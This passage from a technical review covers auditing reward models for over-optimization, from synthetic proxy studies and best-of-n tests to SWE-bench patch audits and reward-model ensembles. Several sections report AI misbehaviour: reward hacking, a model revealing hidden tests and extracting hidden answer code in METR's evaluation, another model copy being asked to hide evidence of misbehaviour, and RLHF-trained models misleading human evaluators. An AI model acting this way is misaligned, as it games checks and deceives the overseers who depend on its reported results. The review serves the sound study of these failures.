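A synthetic setting also lets researchers choose where the proxy errs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Chasing the Tail*, 2025) simulate proxies that rank answers correctly over part of the quality range and in exactly the reverse order over the rest. They assume that the starting policy's gold labels are spread evenly between zero and one. Each proxy assigns the same set of scores to different answers, so the KL divergence depends only on how hard the policy optimizes, not on which proxy it uses. The win rate, the chance that an answer from the optimized policy beats one from the starting policy, has an exact formula.

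The table evaluates that formula for five proxies at four divergences, which are about those of best-of-4, best-of-9, best-of-19 and best-of-100 sampling. An entry of 50 means no improvement on the starting policy.

| Where the proxy reverses the ranking | KL 0.65 | KL 1.3 | KL 2.0 | KL 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| Bottom half of quality | 79 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| Top half of quality | 63 | 60 | 55 | 51 |
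| Top tenth of quality | 80 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| Bottom nine tenths of quality | 49 | 64 | 84 | 99 |

Errors among the worse half of the answers do almost no harm, but the same errors among the better half eventually cancel the whole benefit. A proxy that ranks only the best tenth correctly does slight harm at first but later matches a perfect proxy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the best answers.

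The size of the misjudged region matters too. When the proxy reverses only the top tenth, the win rate peaks at about 93 percent and then falls only slightly, towards 90. The drop is small because, with proxies built this way, the answers that wrongly reach the top are still better than 90 percent of what the starting policy writes. In the simulation, a bad answer can get a top score only if the proxy reverses nearly the whole range, whereas a real reward hack can be among the worst answers and still get a top score.

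A uniform audit that reported only the average gap over the starting policy would find nothing wrong with these proxies, because that average is zero in every row. In the third row, auditing the top half of the scores would also give an average gap of zero, because overrated middling answers cancel out underrated excellent ones. Auditing only the top tenth would show a gap of 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues then trained real policies with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the finished policies, so its judgments served as the gold label. The researchers improved some rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers from a strong model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asking for criteria that would separate them. They improved others the same way, using two answers from a weaker model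 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite).

Rubrics from the stronger pair agreed with GPT-4.1 more often on good answers (45.8 percent against 42.2) and slightly less often on poor ones (66.7 against 67.9). These agreement figures count ties as errors, which is why some are below 50 percent. Policies trained on the stronger-pair rubrics had higher win rates on all four test sets, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points. Rubrics built from four varied pairs did better still. On medical questions, the policy's win rate against a stronger model was 34.4 percent with these rubrics, compared with 21.7 percent with the initial ones. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the four-pair rubrics maintained their performance until late in training.

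The results fit the simulation, but they don't isolate errors at the top as the cause. The accuracy differences are small for a test on 1,000 prompts, and the rubrics that produced the best policies came second in accuracy on good answers and first on poor ones. The "good" answers were those of a better model (Qwen3-8B), not the answers with the highest scores, so the experiment didn't measure the gap on the outputs that a top-score audit would check.

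### Average accuracy as a warning sign

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which its choice matches the gold label. Uniformly drawn pairs are enough to estimate accuracy, so targeted checks would be mostly unnecessary if accuracy predicted the damage done by optimization.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained them from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with the same settings, and compared the two policies' gains in gold score.

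A proxy's accuracy predicted how much of the possible gain a policy achieved, with a rank correlation (1 means two orderings agree perfectly) of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual hit rate, was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

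The choice of answers to compare also mattered. The most informative test for best-of-n was whether the proxy could distinguish middling answers from poor ones, while for reinforcement learning it was whether the proxy could distinguish top answers from middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimizes harder and so depends more on agreement about the best answers. Drawing the test answers from the policy's own model did not consistently help.

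They also checked the normal-noise model. If gold labels and noise are both normal and independent, accuracy alone fixes the share of the proxy's improvement that is real. The relation works out to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√share) / π

so a proxy with 75 percent accuracy should deliver half the improvement that its scores promise, one with 60 percent about a tenth, and one with 90 percent about nine tenths. The measured best-of-n results included clear outliers from this curve. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, its scores hardly fell as n grew, as the normal model predicts. When the gold model was one trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, gold scores dropped noticeably for nearly all the proxies, contrary to the model.

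Randomly flipped labels seem more likely to produce roughly independent noise than the systematic mistakes human raters make, so this was a fairly easy test, and the normal model still failed part of it. But a gold model trained on deliberately wrong labels is an odd stand-in for the truth, and ten copies of one model probably share many of their errors.

### Noise of a known shape

Researchers can set the shape of the noise instead of guessing it. Gui and colleagues did this in 162 synthetic cases that combined three distributions of gold labels, nine kinds of noise and six levels of correlation between proxy and gold, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each case they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and followed best-of-n up to n = 512. They counted a fall only when it was too large to be due to chance.

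| Gold labels | Rose, then fell | Levelled off or unclear | Still highest at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over a range | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Yes or no | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

In the 54 cases with evenly spread gold labels, the results matched the theory closely. All 24 falls came from heavy-tailed noise (Student's t with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom), and they occurred at every level of correlation. Normal noise never produced a fall, and Laplace noise produced plateaus.

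A better proxy delayed and reduced the fall in quality but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tail, the best n rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at a correlation of 0.95, and the loss by n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

In twelve more cases, the spread of the noise depended on quality. When better answers had noisier scores, the gold score was still at its highest at n = 512 in all six cases. When worse answers had noisier scores, the gold score fell in four of the six. In the other two, where proxy and gold were most closely correlated, Gui and colleagues conclude that the fall would occur beyond n = 512.

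Gold labels fell in 69 of the 162 cases. That proportion reflects the noise the researchers chose to simulate and doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail.

There is little evidence about the noise in real reward models. Besides scoring chatbot responses, Kwa and colleagues ran two open reward models on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Scores from the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, looked normally distributed. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha had a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and the researchers could not determine whether it was heavy. Starling's thin-tailed scores for chatbot responses matter more, because no one would deploy a model that outputs random tokens. But each of those responses began with five random tokens instead of a user's question. The test also pooled responses to thousands of different openings, whereas best-of-n compares answers to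 a single prompt.

### Answers that a key can check

Tasks with an answer key need neither the synthetic judge nor the invented noise. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level ones (GSM8K), then scored all the answers with four reward models. They could then plot the share of correct answers against each answer's position in the ranking for its problem. The plot shows whether the highest-scoring answers are correct more often than the rest, though it doesn't strictly measure a gap, since raw scores and correctness have no common scale.

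When the reward models were given both the problem and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and task showed a fall in the share of correct answers that chance couldn't explain. When they were given only the answers, one combination did. Tulu-3, scoring MATH-500 answers, reached its best result at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers had dropped by 6.0 percentage points (interval 3.2 to 8.8). The answers with the top 1 percent of its scores were correct 3.1 points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when the problem was included.

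The drop may have been caused by a change of format, because the failing setup presented the answer as though it were a user's message. Two controls count against the more obvious explanation, that the reward model can't judge an answer without its question. The drop disappeared when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and replaced the problem with a note that it was missing. When they instead attached the wrong problem to each answer, there was no statistically detectable drop. The result is better evidence of how a reward model reacts to unfamiliar input than of a hidden flaw in its normal use.

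The fault also began below the extreme top of the score range. An exact calculation puts the best n at 3, which corresponds to a turning point near the 75th percentile of scores, so about a quarter of uniform checks would land above it.

The larger test used a public collection called PPE, which has 32 answers to each prompt, written by four chat models. PPE covers competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. Thirteen reward models and five tasks gave 65 model-task pairs. For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the average of all 32.

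In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top eighth did no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on the Python exercises.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy (%) | Top eighth minus average (points) | Best n | Loss from best n to best-of-32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
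| InternLM2-7B | 45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus-7B clearly showed the rise and then fall in accuracy that the word "overoptimization" suggests. For four of the others, even picking the higher-scoring of two answers was worse than picking one at random. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were too small to remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

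Starling-7B had the worst ranking accuracy of the six, despite its thin-tailed scores for chatbot responses.

The wrong programs among the highest-scoring outputs were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to parse, define the function the exercise required and include a prose explanation, but less likely to contain examples or test assertions. A human auditor who judged by appearance might well have passed them, which is a reason to run the tests instead. The researchers don't claim that any of these features caused the high scores.

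The failures also depended on which model had written the code. The eighth of answers that Eurus-7B scored highest was 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 wrote the answers and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. For each of the other five reward models, the top eighth was also better than average for some code-writing models and worse for others. Gao and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and gold reward hardly changed with policy size, but their policies came from one family with the same training. A reward model that passes an audit on one company's outputs may fail on another's.

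### Checking the top against checking everything

To test whether checking the top scores gives useful warning, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of the 65 pairs in half. On one half, they compared the top-scoring eighth with the average. If the top eighth was worse, they used that half to choose a cap on n and tested the cap on the other half. They then swapped the halves, for a total of 130 trials. The cap clearly improved the results in nine trials, eight on the Python exercises and one on the science questions.

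The top-eighth measure predicted these nine trials with an AUC of 0.983. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trial in which the cap helped had a stronger warning than a randomly chosen trial in which it didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary ranking accuracy, measured over all the answers, had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without gold labels, had an AUC of only 0.355.

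Ranking accuracy did so well because the failing reward models were bad everywhere. Their accuracies ran from 39 to 54 percent, where chance is 50 percent. A developer would notice this from about a hundred randomly chosen pairs of correct and incorrect programs, without looking at the top scores. The theory also allows for a proxy that is harder to detect because it ranks most answers well and fails only at the top, like the synthetic ones with good overall accuracy, but none of the 65 pairs clearly behaved that way.

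With only nine successes, mostly from one task, the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for either measure. The top-eighth measure has a practical use that accuracy lacks, because it is directly linked to how best-of-n will perform. The caps it triggered raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points on the six bad pairs, but a softer rule that picks at random from all 32 answers, favouring higher-ranked ones, gained just as much.

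### How rare are failures at the top?

The rate of bad pairs depended on the task. On the Python exercises, six of the 13 reward models had a bad top eighth, and on the other four tasks none did. A team that uses reward models to choose code should treat the problem as common, even though only six of the 65 pairs were bad overall.

The rarity of such downturns elsewhere doesn't contradict the theory or the 2022 experiments, because the real pools are so small. A curve that turns down at best-of-500 would show no decline in a pool of 32. In the distance measure of Gao and colleagues, best-of-32 is only half as far from the initial policy as best-of-60,000. Many of the newer reward models are also larger than any of the 2022 proxies, and larger proxies reached their peak later.

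A pool of 32 answers cannot show faults that appear only at more extreme scores. Its highest-ranked answer usually comes from the top few percent of scores, and nothing identifies which of these winners come from the top thousandth. By the bound on rare faults, an error confined to the top thousandth can change the result of best-of-32 by at most 3 percent of the range of the gold label, compared with 23 percent for the mathematics pools of 256 answers. Gui and colleagues therefore leave n at 32 when they find no problem, and they don't recommend going higher.

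Larger pools need many more scores but not many more gold labels. The company with 200 checks could draw 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts, score them with the reward model, and have its experts judge two answers per prompt, the highest-scoring of the first 32 and the highest-scoring of all 1,000. The experts would see a collapse in accuracy between the two, but they would probably miss a six-point loss like Eurus-7B's, because with 100 prompts the standard error of the difference could be as large as seven points.

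## Human checks of real high-scoring outputs

Most developers have neither a synthetic judge nor an answer key, so they have to ask people to judge outputs. OpenAI was sending outputs of optimized policies to paid labellers by 2020, and Anthropic was doing so by 2022. More recently, software maintainers have reviewed code that had already passed its tests. Each team had its own rule for choosing which outputs to check, and that rule determines what the results can show about the rest.

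### Summaries that people liked less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning against a reward model with the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, the researchers trained policies with penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences. Gao and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall using a synthetic judge instead of people.

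The researchers selected outputs by the strength of the penalty. Labellers saw samples from each policy, so the results fairly estimate how good each policy was. The researchers had deliberately over-optimized some of the policies, so pooling all the comparisons would not describe any policy that people would use. The experiment also used an early version of the reward model, so it can't show where the final version would have failed.

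Length was one weakness of the final version. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest reward model tested preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1 percent). When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people. So a reward model can nearly match human judges on average and still favour longer summaries.

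Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older proxy that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 percent, which is chance. That policy had never optimized ROUGE, so it can't have learned to exploit it. Its summaries were better, and they differed from one another in ways that ROUGE doesn't measure. A proxy that passes a check on ordinary outputs can therefore be useless for ranking good ones, even if no one has optimized against it.

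### Labels that follow the policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's response to the same problem. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two answers at each turn, and a reward model learned from their choices. The difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, and people can check that prediction. If one answer scores a point higher, about 73 percent of people should prefer it.

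These predictions were accurate on ordinary pairs of answers. But when the researchers kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model chose the better answer less often, and its accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. Bai and colleagues suggest three reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The last would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated reward model, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the reward model overrated the answers it scored highest.

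The behaviour of the trained policies is better evidence. Crowdworkers' preferences among them did not match the reward model's predictions. Some early policies also gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example urging users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data on harmful requests. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and had picked the more harmful of the two answers. The data therefore showed what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful response would look like, so a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score.

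To address this, they collected new comparisons from crowdworkers talking to the latest policies, roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and trained new policies against it. Because reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a policy's answers, they kept several versions in use at once.

The table shows how many comparisons of helpful answers came from each source and how often the final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on test pairs from that source.

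| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74 |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67 |

The researchers trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, so labels on optimized answers improved the policy more than further labels on ordinary ones.

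The combined data are much less useful for describing a policy. An average over all three sources depends on how many comparisons Anthropic collected from each, and no single model produces answers in those proportions. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so differences between early and late batches may partly reflect changes in the labellers.

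### Convincing wrong answers

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a way to choose outputs on which the proxy was almost certainly wrong. They trained a reward model at OpenAI to judge each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. A solution's score was the model's estimated probability that every step was correct. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and these marks were the gold labels.

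Every problem had a known final answer, so a computer could also easily identify solutions that ended wrongly. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem, ranked them with their current best reward model, and sent labellers the highest-ranked ones with wrong final answers, which they called "convincing". Apart from occasional mistakes in the automatic grading, each of these solutions contained at least one bad step that the reward model had missed. The team repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the reward model after each.

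In an earlier phase, 85.1 percent of the labelled solutions ended correctly. Labellers in that phase judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved, which kept it on track. The new rule excluded correct solutions, so only 13.2 percent ended correctly, and those came from grading errors or from researchers who had added them on purpose. Neither figure measures how often the model solved problems. An auditor who took the second at face value would mistakenly conclude that the reward model's highest-scoring solutions were nearly always wrong.

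Lightman and colleagues saw this problem when training another reward model to predict only whether a whole solution was correct. They judged the labelled set too biased towards wrong answers, so they used 100 uniformly sampled solutions per problem instead.

The team couldn't afford to repeat the human labelling with a different selection rule, so they used a synthetic judge to estimate the value of their rule. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four fifths of the solutions chosen for labelling were the wrong answers it scored highest, and the rest were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions. Choosing this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing uniformly. Retraining the small model between rounds, as the team had done with human labels, was unstable in this test and brought no improvement.

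The company with 10,000 chatbot answers could use the same rule if it had a second quick check, such as a program that tests whether the links in an answer work. Its experts would then read the highest-scoring answers with broken links. This rule finds only errors that the second check can detect. In the mathematics data, labellers would almost never have received a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, however highly the reward model rated it.

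### Code that passed its tests

When code is scored by tests, auditing the highest-scoring outputs means checking the ones that passed. Several audits have done this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes certain tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined all 877 passing patches from three systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8 percent of the patches failed.

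They then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. A language model compared each patch with the human developers' fix and wrote new tests that only one of the two would pass. These tests showed that 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected points for having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The AI system's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

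| System | Issues solved, as reported (%) | After running all the projects' tests (%) | After removing every patch that behaved differently from the human fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2 | 57.0 | 44.0 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2 | 55.6 | 40.8 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 49.2 | 38.6 |

The last column is too harsh, because behaving differently from the human fix isn't always an error. It still shows that the ranking of systems depends on the check, since LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.2.

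The researchers read 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently. They found 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly right, and couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue hadn't specified the behaviour in question. Assuming the sample was typical, they estimated that 11.0 percent of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the reported success rates by 6.4 points on average. That estimate counts the undecided patches as right, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31 percent. Nobody read the patches for which neither kind of test revealed a problem, so the 11 percent estimate is probably low.

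The people who maintain these projects apply a stricter standard. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. They read every patch from those projects that passed the benchmark's tests, so passing was the only selection rule.

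Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the benchmark (standard error 2.7).

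METR repeated the comparison with a lower bar, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human patches met this bar. The AI models' scores were still roughly half of their benchmark scores, so the difference isn't just a matter of taste.

Wang and colleagues' 11 percent and METR's half are compatible. Wang and colleagues asked whether a patch was demonstrably wrong, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept it, which also depends on readability and the project's conventions. The two studies also examined different AI systems. A gap is hard to interpret unless the auditor says which gold label it refers to.

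METR cautions that the AI models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It also says that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later models.

### How to count a cheat

An auditor who finds cheating in an output must still decide what to do with the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it improved the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

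METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

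Counting cheats as successes takes the proxy score at face value. Counting them as failures is METR's usual method, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them works only if the remaining attempts resemble the discarded ones, and here it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two larger values therefore describe tasks much longer than any in the test. The estimate is so unstable because it depends heavily on whether the model succeeds at the longest tasks, and every attempt at some of those involved cheating.

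METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed may not apply to the same model under other instructions. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information, but METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions.

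### An audit of the hardest problems

Targeted checks can also focus on the lowest-scoring outputs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

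The 59.4 percent covers only the 138 audited problems, so it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full 500. If the reviewers were right, at least that many problems are faulty. They did not examine the other 362, so the audit alone is consistent with any total from 16 percent to 89 percent of the benchmark.

The rate for the 138 audited problems also cannot be extended to the rest of the benchmark, because the audit selected problems that a model had repeatedly failed, and faulty tests cause such failures. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. The rest of the benchmark probably has fewer such faults.

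METR's data are consistent with this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The review can't establish how many tests are too strict, because the sample is small and a failed patch may be wrong.

Tests that are too lenient let wrong patches pass, so the problem looks easy and is less likely to enter an audit of the hardest problems. Wang and colleagues and METR's maintainers examined passing patches and mostly found tests that were too lenient, while OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing and found tests that were too strict. Because of how the samples were chosen, neither kind of audit could have found much of the kind of fault that the other found.

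Epoch AI, a research organization, was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. That would be 25 to 50 problems, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found among the 138. Unless the two organizations defined a faulty problem differently, the lower bound from the targeted audit rules out Epoch AI's estimate, even though the audit can't measure the overall rate.

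### When the checker is persuaded

All of these audits assume that people judge the outputs correctly. This assumption is weakest for the highest-scoring outputs, because a policy trained to score well on a proxy for human judgement may also learn to produce outputs that people mistakenly approve.

Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In their own project, they trained the labellers carefully and monitored their work. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

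Bai and colleagues did not filter their crowdworkers by agreement, and the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues didn't expect the crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If the same crowdworkers had audited the highest-scoring answers, they would have approved many of these links.

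*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to answer questions and write programs. Human evaluators judged the results. The researchers concluded that an imperfect reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

In a further experiment, they rewarded the models only for giving the correct answer or writing a program that passed all its tests. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models had no incentive to explain their answers well, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked the answers as unsure. Human approval can therefore overrate a policy trained to win approval and underrate one trained to be correct, so an auditor who used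 approval as the gold label to compare the two might choose the worse one.

Testing the human checkers helps to some extent. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers only after testing them on 30 questions with known faults, and kept mixing similar questions into their later work. METR used 47 human-written patches for a similar purpose and found that maintainers rejected nearly a third of them, even though their own projects had already accepted these patches.

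Test questions measure how often people err on the outputs that researchers choose to plant. Unless those include wrong answers that score highly and look right, the results will be of little use for judging how easily a checker is fooled at the top. Where a task has an answer key, an auditor could plant convincing wrong answers like those in Lightman and colleagues' study, withhold the key, and count how many the experts approve. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answers, so their data can't provide this count. Most chatbot answers have no key, so a careful expert is the best available judge.

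Better models could also make the problem harder to notice. METR was somewhat reassured that it could see GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught other incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

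## Auditing where reward models disagree

Besides the proxy score, disagreement between reward models is another cheap guide to where a reward model errs. In a disagreement audit, a company trains several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preference data, scores every answer with each model, and sends its experts the answers whose scores differ most.

Many different parameter settings let a reward model fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well. The resulting models give similar scores to answers that resemble the training data, because the data constrain them there, but their scores can diverge on unfamiliar answers. Disagreement should therefore be a sign that an answer is unfamiliar, and a policy tends to produce more such answers as optimization moves it away from its starting point.

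### Building an ensemble

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to change the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on identical data. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer, which produces the score. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data by training each member on a random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, saved computation by attaching many final layers, called heads, to one shared network. A penalty kept each head close to its own random starting point so the heads stayed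 different.

In all three designs, most of what the members have learned comes from a single pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on selected outputs. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above its average for a single draw. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. Two models picked the same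 winner 43 percent of the time if they shared pretraining and 26 percent if they didn't. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

Different seeds may be enough to produce a diverse ensemble in other settings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that seeds alone did so for reward networks that compare recorded sequences of an agent's behaviour. It also tests a substitute called dropout, which runs one network several times, switching off random parts of its last layer each time, and compares the results. Gleave and Irving suspect that language reward models are harder to diversify because fine-tuning leaves them all close to the same pretrained model.

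### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the ensemble members' scores for an answer. But a reward model's scores include an arbitrary offset that can vary by prompt, so two members could differ by five points on every answer to a prompt and still rank the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this arbitrariness by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

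Disagreement can also be measured by having each member predict the probability that people will prefer one answer to another, then taking the variance of those probabilities. The offsets then cancel. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this measure to choose which clips of simulated robots and Atari games to show people, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it with ten members. Its weakness is that probabilities flatten out near certainty. If one member scores an answer five points above its rival and another scores it ten points above, their predictions are 99.3 percent and 99.995 percent. The variance is almost zero, although one member's score gap is twice the other's.

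### Answers on which people themselves split

A reward model can be unsure about a comparison because it has seen too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree about which answer is better (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels would reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

If all five models in an ensemble predict a 50 percent chance that one answer is better, the choice is probably a matter of taste. If two predict 90 percent, two predict 10 percent and one predicts 50, the average is still 50 percent, but the models have learned different things and a label would show which of them are wrong. A single model's prediction of 50 percent can't distinguish these cases. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses this contrast in a selection rule for robot training, which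 looks for pairs on which the models are individually confident but contradict one another.

The distinction matters to an auditor because one expert's verdict on an evenly split case is close to random. Labellers agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time in typical preference data, according to Coste and colleagues, so such cases are common. An audit that targets the answers a single reward model is least certain about would use many of its checks on them.

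### The error that every member shares

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the members don't have in common. Suppose that each of k members makes errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. We can then split each member's error into a shared part, with variance rv, and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)v. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect the differences between them, and neither does the gold label. The expected variance of the scores across members is therefore

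expected disagreement = v(1 − r)

Averaging the members' scores shrinks the separate parts by a factor of k but leaves the shared part whole:

error variance of the ensemble mean = v(r + (1 − r)/k)

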